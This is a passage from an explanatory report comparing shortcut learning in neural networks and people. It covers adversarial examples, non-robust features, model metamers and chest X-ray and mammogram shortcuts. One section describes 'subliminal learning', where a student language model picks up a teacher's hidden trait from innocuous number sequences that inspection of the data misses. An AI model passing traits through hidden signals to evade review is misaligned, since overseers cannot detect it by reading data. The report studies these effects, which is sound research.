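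The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the category, and a network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. Networks trained to sort waterbirds from landbirds also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in the wrong setting. As a rule of thumb, engineers can be suspicious of any large, vivid feature that correlates with the label.

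Availability would also explain why ResNet50 leaned towards the rival cue in *Feature blindness* even when shape was just as reliable. Hermann and colleagues defined availability for networks, but the tests without shape come close to measuring it in people. Overall colour was highly available to people, patch size was less so, and the colour of a segment and the location of a patch were hardly available at all. All four cues were available enough for the network to learn.

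An easy cue can also prevent a learner from learning a harder one. Psychologists call one form of this in animals "blocking", which Leon Kamin described in rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a noise comes before a shock. The experimenter then adds a light to the noise. When the rat later sees the light alone, it shows little fear, whereas a rat that skipped the first stage does fear the light. Blocking is a standard textbook finding, though some laboratories have failed to reproduce it.

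Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an explanation in 1972 that looks much like the training of a network:

change in V<sub>light</sub> = learning rate × (λ − V<sub>noise</sub> − V<sub>light</sub>)

V is how strongly the animal expects a shock from each signal, and λ is how strong an expectation the shock justifies. If the noise already predicts the shock fully, V<sub>noise</sub> equals λ. The rat does not yet expect a shock from the light, so the bracket starts at zero and the rat learns nothing about the light. Similarly, a network that already gets its examples right has little error left to learn from.

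LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that something similar can happen in a small nonlinear network. The correct rule in their problem depends on whether two input values differ, so neither value is useful alone. A third value matches the right answer in nearly every example. The network learns to use the third value first, and very quickly. It then gets most examples right by a wide margin, so the corrections shrink and it barely learns the correct rule. Its accuracy approaches 100% where the third value agrees with the right answer and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the correct rule without the third value.

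The rat learns about the noise in a separate first stage, whereas the network has both cues from the beginning and learns the easy one sooner. The proof also requires the easy cue to be almost perfectly reliable. When that cue was less reliable, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary signs that the network eventually learned the correct rule too, but kept the shortcut.

People in *Feature blindness* showed a similar effect with the colour of the whole figure. When colour was the only cue, they learned it almost immediately and were right 94.40% of the time after 100 trials. When shape worked too, about half learned little or nothing about colour. The pattern was the same for patch size. Accuracy using patch size was 52.40% when it was the only cue and at chance when shape was also present, although people had more practice with patch size alone.

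Competition of this kind cannot explain why people failed to learn the single segment and the single patch, because they failed even when there was no other cue to learn. Removing the easy cue from the training material therefore does not always correct a learner. It worked for the network with all four cues that Malhotra and colleagues tried, but for people it worked with only two.

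## Signals that machines use and people cannot see

In *Feature blindness*, people could see the coloured patches that they failed to learn from, but adversarial examples seem to depend on signals that people cannot see at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after changes too small for anyone to notice. Adversarial examples are the strongest evidence for the alien view, but researchers disagree about how much they prove.

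### How invisible changes add up

The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which explains the effect with a very simple classifier. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the total is +2.

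Now change every pixel value by 0.004, which is about one step on the 256-step scale that digital pictures normally use. Lower the value where the weight is positive and raise it where the weight is negative. Each change then lowers the total by 0.00004 on average, and 100,000 of them lower it by 4. The new total is −2, so the classifier answers "gibbon". In general:

change in total = ε × m × n

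Here ε is the change to each pixel value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A larger n makes the attack stronger without making it easier to see. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only one or two hundredths, because about half the changes would raise it and half would lower it.

A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but an attacker can still calculate which direction to move each pixel value to increase the network's error, then move them all by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with ε set to a quarter of the full brightness range, a change people can see but that leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.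 Including altered digits in the training, a method now called adversarial training, reduced a network's error rate on them to 17.9%.

The sum explains well how adversarial pictures are possible, but it explains less well what happens inside a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a single sum in the small region between a picture and its adversarial version, and found that it behaved less like one there than in random directions. The sum also does not explain why the network has those weights. They might be an accident of training, or the network might have learned them because they help it to recognise pandas.

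### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights do help. By a feature they mean any number computed from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two categories labelled +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label *y*:

average of y × f(x) > 0

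A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture *x*. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can reverse what the feature indicates. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs contain many such features, that networks learn them because training rewards any cue that helps predict the label, and that adversarial changes work by reversing what these features indicate.

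Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for example, turn every "dog" into "frog".
3. They altered each photograph slightly until the network gave the new label.
4. They saved the altered photograph with its new label. To a person, the result was a collection of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog marked "frog".
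5. They trained a new network on this collection alone.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They also did this with a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives accuracy in the final test. Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
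| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. Every picture labelled "frog" looked like a dog, so a network that learned what a person would learn from the collection would have called real dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The new network instead recognised many real frogs. It could only have learned to do so from the tiny changes, because nothing a person could see in the collection connected frogs with the word "frog".

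The second network learned to recognise real frogs from those changes, so they were not just noise that happened to upset the first network. Something in them must also be present in ordinary photographs of frogs. That would also explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

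The result has held up when others repeated the experiment. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with labels set by a fixed rule. The second figure is ten points lower than the original but still far above guessing.

### Whether the patterns are real

Some of the accuracy could come from visible features, because the small changes may add a faint trace of a real frog. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that these traces can account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Such traces are unlikely to explain the result with the fixed rule, where a faint trace of a frog would have to outweigh a clear dog.

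Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one network. To find out how common such bugs are, the team trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. An altered picture that also changes the copies' answers probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the attacked network is probably a bug. About half of the successful attacks left the copies' answers almost unchanged when the attacker could change each pixel value by only 1 step out of 255, but almost none did when the limit was 8 steps.

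Crawford and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment with pictures made to fool one network but not its copies. Training on them gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. This control shows that a network learns about real frogs from relabelled pictures only if the changes use something that other networks also respond to. Only some adversarial examples do this, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their explanation doesn't cover all of them.

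*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious objection to the alien view. Li and colleagues reasoned that a truly useful feature, such as the ones people rely on, should be useful however a network is trained. They extracted the invisible patterns from a network trained on labels and tested them with three training methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise. Researchers then add a simple classifier to the network to measure what it has learned.

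The scores below are from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Each score is the model's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy that the same training method reached with ordinary pictures.

| Training method | Visible features only | Invisible patterns only |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are more like shortcuts specific to one training method than real features of the world. Adversarial examples supported this, because they transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even ones with the same design.

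This is good evidence that the patterns are narrow, but not that they are noise. A network trained on labels can still use them to recognise photographs it has never seen, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed from their main experiment. The result is more useful for predicting failures. An engineer who knows how one network fails can expect similar failures in another trained the same way, but should be more careful about expecting them in one trained differently.

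Another reply, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), makes the patterns seem less foreign by proposing that many of them are small parts of features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network might respond to a tiny, highly predictive piece of a whisker, and an attacker could imitate that piece without drawing anything a person would recognise. If so, the network is using real features of the cat, but at a much finer scale than a person does. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports that the changes made by common attacks contain features that people can identify.

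Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the invisible patterns from training pictures by rebuilding each picture to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks better than usual. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network classified 42.2% of pictures correctly under a weak attack, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. Under a stronger attack it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network still used invisible patterns, which it could apparently recover from the visible ones. This fits the idea that the two are entangled, and it means that cleaning the data is not enough.

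### Showing the altered pictures to people

Most of this work assumed that adversarial changes don't affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 38 people. The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. In each session, people chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing.

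Most people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals: 29 of 35 with pets, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with vegetables. If the changes had no effect, about half should have been less accurate. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports the drop in accuracy as about 10%.

To check whether the alterations simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also made a version of each picture with its alteration turned upside down. This should spoil the picture just as much, but it hardly ever fooled the networks. 22 of 35, 16 of 24 and 23 of 32 people were less accurate with the alterations the right way up than upside down. In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". With all three pairs, they chose the category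 the picture had been altered towards significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

So networks and people share some sensitivity to these changes. But the changes were visible, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to invisible signals. Elsayed and colleagues altered each pixel value by 32 steps out of 255, over thirty times as much as in the worked example, to make the effect more likely to carry over to people. The effect was also much weaker in people than in machines. The altered pictures fooled two networks that weren't used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time, while people with no time limit generally still saw the right animal. Later, in 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that adversarial changes had small but reliable effects on people's choices.

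This kind of bias is much weaker than the effect on networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) says a true human counterpart would require being able to take any picture, such as one of bananas, and change it slightly so that people see anything chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. Optical illusions don't meet this standard, and neither do pictures that are ambiguous or hard to make out, or a cat that people mistake for a dog slightly more often at a glance.

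### Guessing what the machine saw

People might be able to predict a network's mistake even if they would never make it themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Some pictures were patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as a round golden blob it called a bagel. Others looked like coloured television static, and others were ordinary photographs or digits with visible alterations. They reported that in each of eight experiments, most with about 200 people, between 81% and 98% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

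Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. When there were 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the machine on just two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the machine by this measure. They then used the same data to work out how often people chose the machine's label.

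| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "what is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
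| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column shows that people's guesses contain some information about the machine's answers, and the second shows how much, which is what matters for predicting failures. With 48 labels, people did almost five times as well as chance but were still wrong nine times out of ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on at least half of the pictures.

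Much of the agreement between people and the network came from a few pictures. For example, one that the network called a chainlink fence looked like one. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. Other pictures fell in between. Their colour or curves suited several labels, and Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used these features to rule out the least plausible labels.

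They tested this with ten of the pictures. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, they offered "volcano" along with three other plausible labels, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement with the network was 28.5%, against a chance level of 25%. This is a small effect, with a Cohen's *d* (the distance from chance divided by the spread of people's scores) of 0.30. With randomly chosen alternatives, agreement was 49.8% and *d* was 1.54. The network was more than 99% confident of its label, although it had all of these alternatives available.

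Dujmović and colleagues looked for rival labels that would fit the images, so 28.5% probably underestimates people's ability in general. Zhou and Firestone used random labels, which probably made the task too easy. How well a working engineer would do depends on the alternatives he has in mind, and he usually has no list to choose from.

In a second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used two different sets of pictures that the network gave the same ten labels. People agreed with the network well above chance on one set (*d* = 2.01) and well below chance on the other (*d* = 0.99 in the wrong direction). The researchers had chosen the sets in an earlier trial as the best and worst examples, so a difference was expected. But the below-chance result counts against the idea that a network must have a human concept of penguins because it once labelled a penguin-like picture a penguin. In later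 experiments, people agreed with the machine no more than chance on some kinds of adversarial images.

Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people could decipher everything. They doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, even when choosing between two labels, but gave two reasons not to put much weight on this. The first is that such attacks are fragile, since turning or resizing the picture slightly usually restores the right answer. Crawford and colleagues, however, found that 95% of their ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label after small random rotations, crops and colour changes of the kind the network had trained with. The second reason is that people may be limited by what their eyes can detect. In many copies of the panda picture, the changes are too small to alter a single pixel on the screen, so people never receive the signal that the network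 does.

The second reason is convincing but limited. A network may share human-like ideas of pandas and gibbons with a person who cannot see the gibbon because the signal never reached his eyes. This does not help predict failures, though, because an engineer cannot see a cue that the eye does not register, whatever the cause. Whether to call such a cue alien depends partly on how the word is defined.

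### Pictures that only the network finds alike

Adversarial examples are pairs of pictures that look the same to people but that a network processes differently. Other pairs look different to people but are processed by a network as the same. *MAME*, a study of human vision, defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For people, two different mixtures of light that look like the same yellow are metamers. Researchers can make metamers for a network by choosing a photograph, recording the numbers the network produces for it at some layer, and then adjusting a different input until the network produces nearly the same numbers.

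If the network grouped things as people do, its metamers should also look alike to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that people could not recognise such inputs. Weak eyesight is less likely to explain this result than the panda, because people can easily see the difference between the metamer and the original, and the network does not respond to something they consider essential.

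In the dispute over invisible patterns, Li and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's last internal layer responded as it did to a real photograph. The result still looked like noise when they used an ordinary network, but it looked something like the photograph when they used an adversarially trained one. So training can reduce this difference between people and networks.

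### An artefact or a discovery

In 2020 Buckner, the philosopher who defended networks against the charge of mere reward hacking, argued that patterns like these might be artefacts or might be real regularities that only machines can use. Suppose one camera took most of the frog pictures and left a faint pattern of noise in them. The pattern would predict "frog" very well in those pictures but fail on pictures from a new camera. It would be an ordinary shortcut, like the photographer's tag on the horse pictures, except that people couldn't see it. If the pattern instead came from the fine structure of frog skin, it would predict frogs wherever they were photographed, and a network that used it would be detecting a real property of frogs that people can't see.

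Ilyas and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Their test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a quirk of the collection would have helped on both. Settling the question would take an out-of-distribution test, with photographs of new frogs taken with new cameras. The patterns fail under other training methods, which is weak evidence that they are artefacts, since a method can also miss a real regularity. The whisker hypothesis suggests that the patterns are real regularities.

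An engineer should want to remove a signal that is an artefact, but removing a real regularity makes the model less accurate just to make it easier to understand. The same choice arises with X-rays, where networks seem to use cues that doctors cannot find.

### A fondness for cats, passed on in numbers

Text can also carry signals that people miss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats. They then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982" and trained a second model, the student, on its output, which didn't mention cats. Afterwards the student sometimes showed the same obsession, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably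 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small model from Google.

This resembles the experiment with relabelled photographs. In both, one model leaves a pattern in some data that people don't see when they inspect it, and a second model learns from that pattern. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the second network went on to recognise real frogs, so the pattern had some connection with frogs in the world. But nobody has a comparable reason to think that numbers written by people who love cats have anything in common. The pattern in the numbers may only reveal something about how these models work.

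*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* goes further and attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of retraining a model that leaves its original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. If that is right, subliminal learning is much less general than it first appeared, and a developer might avoid it by retraining all of the model's weights. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, where the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how it retrains them for customers.

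Either way, a developer cannot count on finding such a trait by reading the training data, however carefully. Pfungst had a similar problem with von Osten's head movements, and he solved it by experimenting on the horse. A developer could likewise question the student model before and after training, which would reveal a new fondness for cats if the questions covered animals.

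## Doctors and machines reading the same scans

Radiologists and neural networks look for the same diseases in the same X-rays, and a wrong answer can harm a patient. Medical imaging is therefore a good place to study shortcuts that arise when no experimenter has deliberately added a cue.

Much of the evidence about machines comes from three studies of chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that several teams had published early in the pandemic (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that networks could learn to predict patients' self-reported race (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022).

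All three studies report their results as an AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray from a patient with the condition than to a random one from a patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Network predicts | Training images | AUC, new images from the same source | AUC, images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
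| Pneumonia | Mount Sinai Hospital | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Pneumonia | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |
| COVID-19 | Either of two mixed collections | about 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Reported race | Any of three large collections | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |

### Which hospital took the picture

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital, which scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUC of 0.861.

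They then tested whether networks exploit such a difference. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the usual test, which uses new images from the same hospitals, and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the usual test and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

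Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in a corner of the picture. Covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. This evidence is limited because each region in the network's last layer also contains information from surrounding parts of the picture, which may include the token. The researchers suspected that the network also used differences in equipment, processing or image compression, but could not say which.

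A network could also tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The researchers found out only by looking through the images themselves that the emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners and stored its images with black and white reversed.

Doctors also expect more pneumonia among very ill patients on a ward, and they are right to. But a doctor would assume that the network's score describes only the lungs. If the score already reflects where the patient was, the doctor may count that fact twice.

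### A letter in the corner

The COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. In the first collection, the 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, while all the negative ones came from NIH, so a detector could use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell them apart. When tested on outside images, the detectors that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost about half of their advantage over guessing, with AUC falling from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76. The drop persisted with simpler networks and with stricter labels.

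Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimated probability of disease for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive patient's estimate fell only to about 99%, so the detector was also using other features, which may or may not have been real signs of disease. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimate.

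An outside test can miss some shortcuts. Positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both collections that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a detector that relied on position would have kept some of its accuracy in the outside test.

The team had suspected a shortcut from the way the data were assembled, without needing to know how radiologists go wrong. They had expected fewer problems in the second collection, whose images all came from one region of Spain, but detectors trained on it also failed on images from outside it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the answer in a public COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful collection therefore seems to remove at least some of these cues.

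The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, wrote in its announcement of the study that AI models, "like humans", tend to look for shortcuts. That may be true, but the study did not test humans.

### Race, and cues that nobody has located

Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race almost as accurately on scans from other hospitals, so a mark specific to one hospital is an unlikely explanation. The team also tested several other explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with about 0.65. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

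One result suggests that disease does play a part, since a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases reached only 0.75. The finding may also depend on the type of scan. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately and transferred poorly to other institutions when doing so. The race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

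Gichoya and colleagues report that experts generally consider it impossible to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but they report no test of doctors. People still often describe the task as something that networks can do and doctors cannot. Nobody gave radiologists thousands of X-rays with the patient's race as feedback, which is how the networks learned. Pfungst learned to read a movement that thirteen observers had missed, so a lack of practice may explain part of the difference, though the filtered images make it unlikely to explain all of it.

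The ability to predict race would become a shortcut if a network meant to detect disease used race in place of signs of disease. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this happens but did not demonstrate it. They base their suspicion on earlier studies, which found that networks more often wrongly classified Black patients as healthy.

Most of the other cues, including the token, the letters, the shoulders and the reversed colours, are easy to see once someone points them out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives chest drains and surgical ink on skin as further examples. A drain is a misleading cue because doctors insert it to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains will find the patients who already have treatment and may miss those who need it. A test at another hospital could also fail to reveal this shortcut, since doctors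 there use drains too.

The traces a hospital leaves across the image and whatever indicates race belong in a different group, because nobody has located them. People might still be able to see them. Someone who knew to compare two stacks of X-rays might notice a slight difference in contrast, but a radiologist reading one patient's scan has no reason to make that comparison.

### What radiologists miss

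In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, in five CT scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices in the study noticed it.

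This is a real failure, but it differs from the network's. The radiologists were looking for the right thing and overlooked something else, whereas a network that relies on a token can be right about pneumonia for the wrong reason. Being asked to find nodules doesn't fully excuse the radiologists, because *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that they train to detect findings outside the main purpose of a scan. They don't train to look for gorillas, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar experiments with findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

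"Satisfaction of search" sounds more like a shortcut. It means that radiologists who find one abnormality are more likely to miss a second. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram also showed a sign of cancer in the left breast, which doctors noticed only after a later CT scan. The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists stop looking because the first find satisfies them. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that when Berbaum and colleagues tested this about 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. A newer experiment, *Satisfaction of search*, did link missed second targets to stopping early, but it used a task that only imitated scan reading. Researchers still disagree about what causes this well-established error.

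The closest human parallel to the pneumonia detector involves base rates. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a search experiment in which people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. Like the network, these people responded to how common the target was as well as to the picture. But they learned the rate from the series of images, while the network inferred it from signs in each image of which hospital it came from.

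### Blurring the same mammograms

The errors above come from separate studies with different tasks. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, gave radiologists and networks the same 720 breast exams, blurred to varying degrees to remove fine detail. Ten radiologists each read every exam once, at one of nine levels from sharp to very blurred, while the networks read every exam at every level. If blurring makes a reader worse at telling cancers from other cases, the reader must have been using the lost detail.

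Whether radiologists and networks responded alike to blurring depended on the type of cancer. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny white specks of calcium, and blurring these made both radiologists and networks worse. Blurring soft tissue lesions, such as masses, made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists. If Makino and colleagues had analysed the two types together, they would have concluded that radiologists and networks responded alike.

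Seven radiologists also marked the areas they found most suspicious in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, most of the fine detail that the networks used lay outside those areas. The radiologists didn't need this detail, although it was available to them, since most of the blurring was strong enough for radiologists to see. Eyesight therefore doesn't explain the difference here, though it might with adversarial examples.

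The networks didn't need the fine detail either. When Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images, these separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as before. The original networks had apparently come to depend on the detail anyway. We don't yet know whether it was a shortcut, because the study did not test whether it misleads networks at other hospitals. The study also included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

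### Current and approved systems

Newer systems that answer written questions about X-rays can take a shortcut by relying on the question instead of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked such systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then swapped each X-ray for one that called for the opposite answer. One model answered yes whatever the image. Four others used the image, but after the swap they did not change about half of the answers they had originally got right. A medical model given only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems given images.

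Asadi reports that a small model trained on questions and answers, without any images, beat both frontier models and radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark. Like the sentence classifier, it could learn the question writers' habits from many examples. The radiologists' lower score is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of a lack of skill.

A shortcut can also be a real medical finding. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits X-rays to add or remove a finding. Its results suggest that leading models partly infer one disease from signs of another that often accompanies it. Doctors do this too, and it is often sensible, but it fails when a patient has only one of the two diseases.

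Regulatory approval doesn't rule out a shortcut. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical ink with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. A dermatologist knows why the ink is there and might have guessed this shortcut after seeing how often ink appeared in the training pictures.

### What each reader had learned

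These studies have an advantage over the experiments with coloured patches because their cues arose in ordinary hospital work, including some that an experimenter would not have thought of, such as the reversed colours in one department. The harm has been harder to observe. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason so few such models were fit for clinics.

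The main weakness of the field evidence is that nobody controlled what each reader had learned. The networks learned from images and labels, while radiologists also studied anatomy, examined patients and found out later whether some of their diagnoses were right. Even the labels differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A network that gave higher scores to Mount Sinai's images was therefore partly learning how the doctors there wrote their reports.

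Makino and colleagues could retrain their networks on blurred mammograms but had no practical way to retrain the radiologists. Their results show which detail each group depended on when tested, but not whether radiologists would have come to rely on the same fine detail if they, like the networks, had learned only from labelled images.

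## What "alien" means, and what makes a comparison fair

So far, this report has used "alien" only to mean that machine shortcuts rest on cues or processes foreign to people. Writers on AI use the word in several senses, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four senses. A machine may be alien in its origin and abilities, its goals, the ideas it produces, or the distinctions it makes internally.

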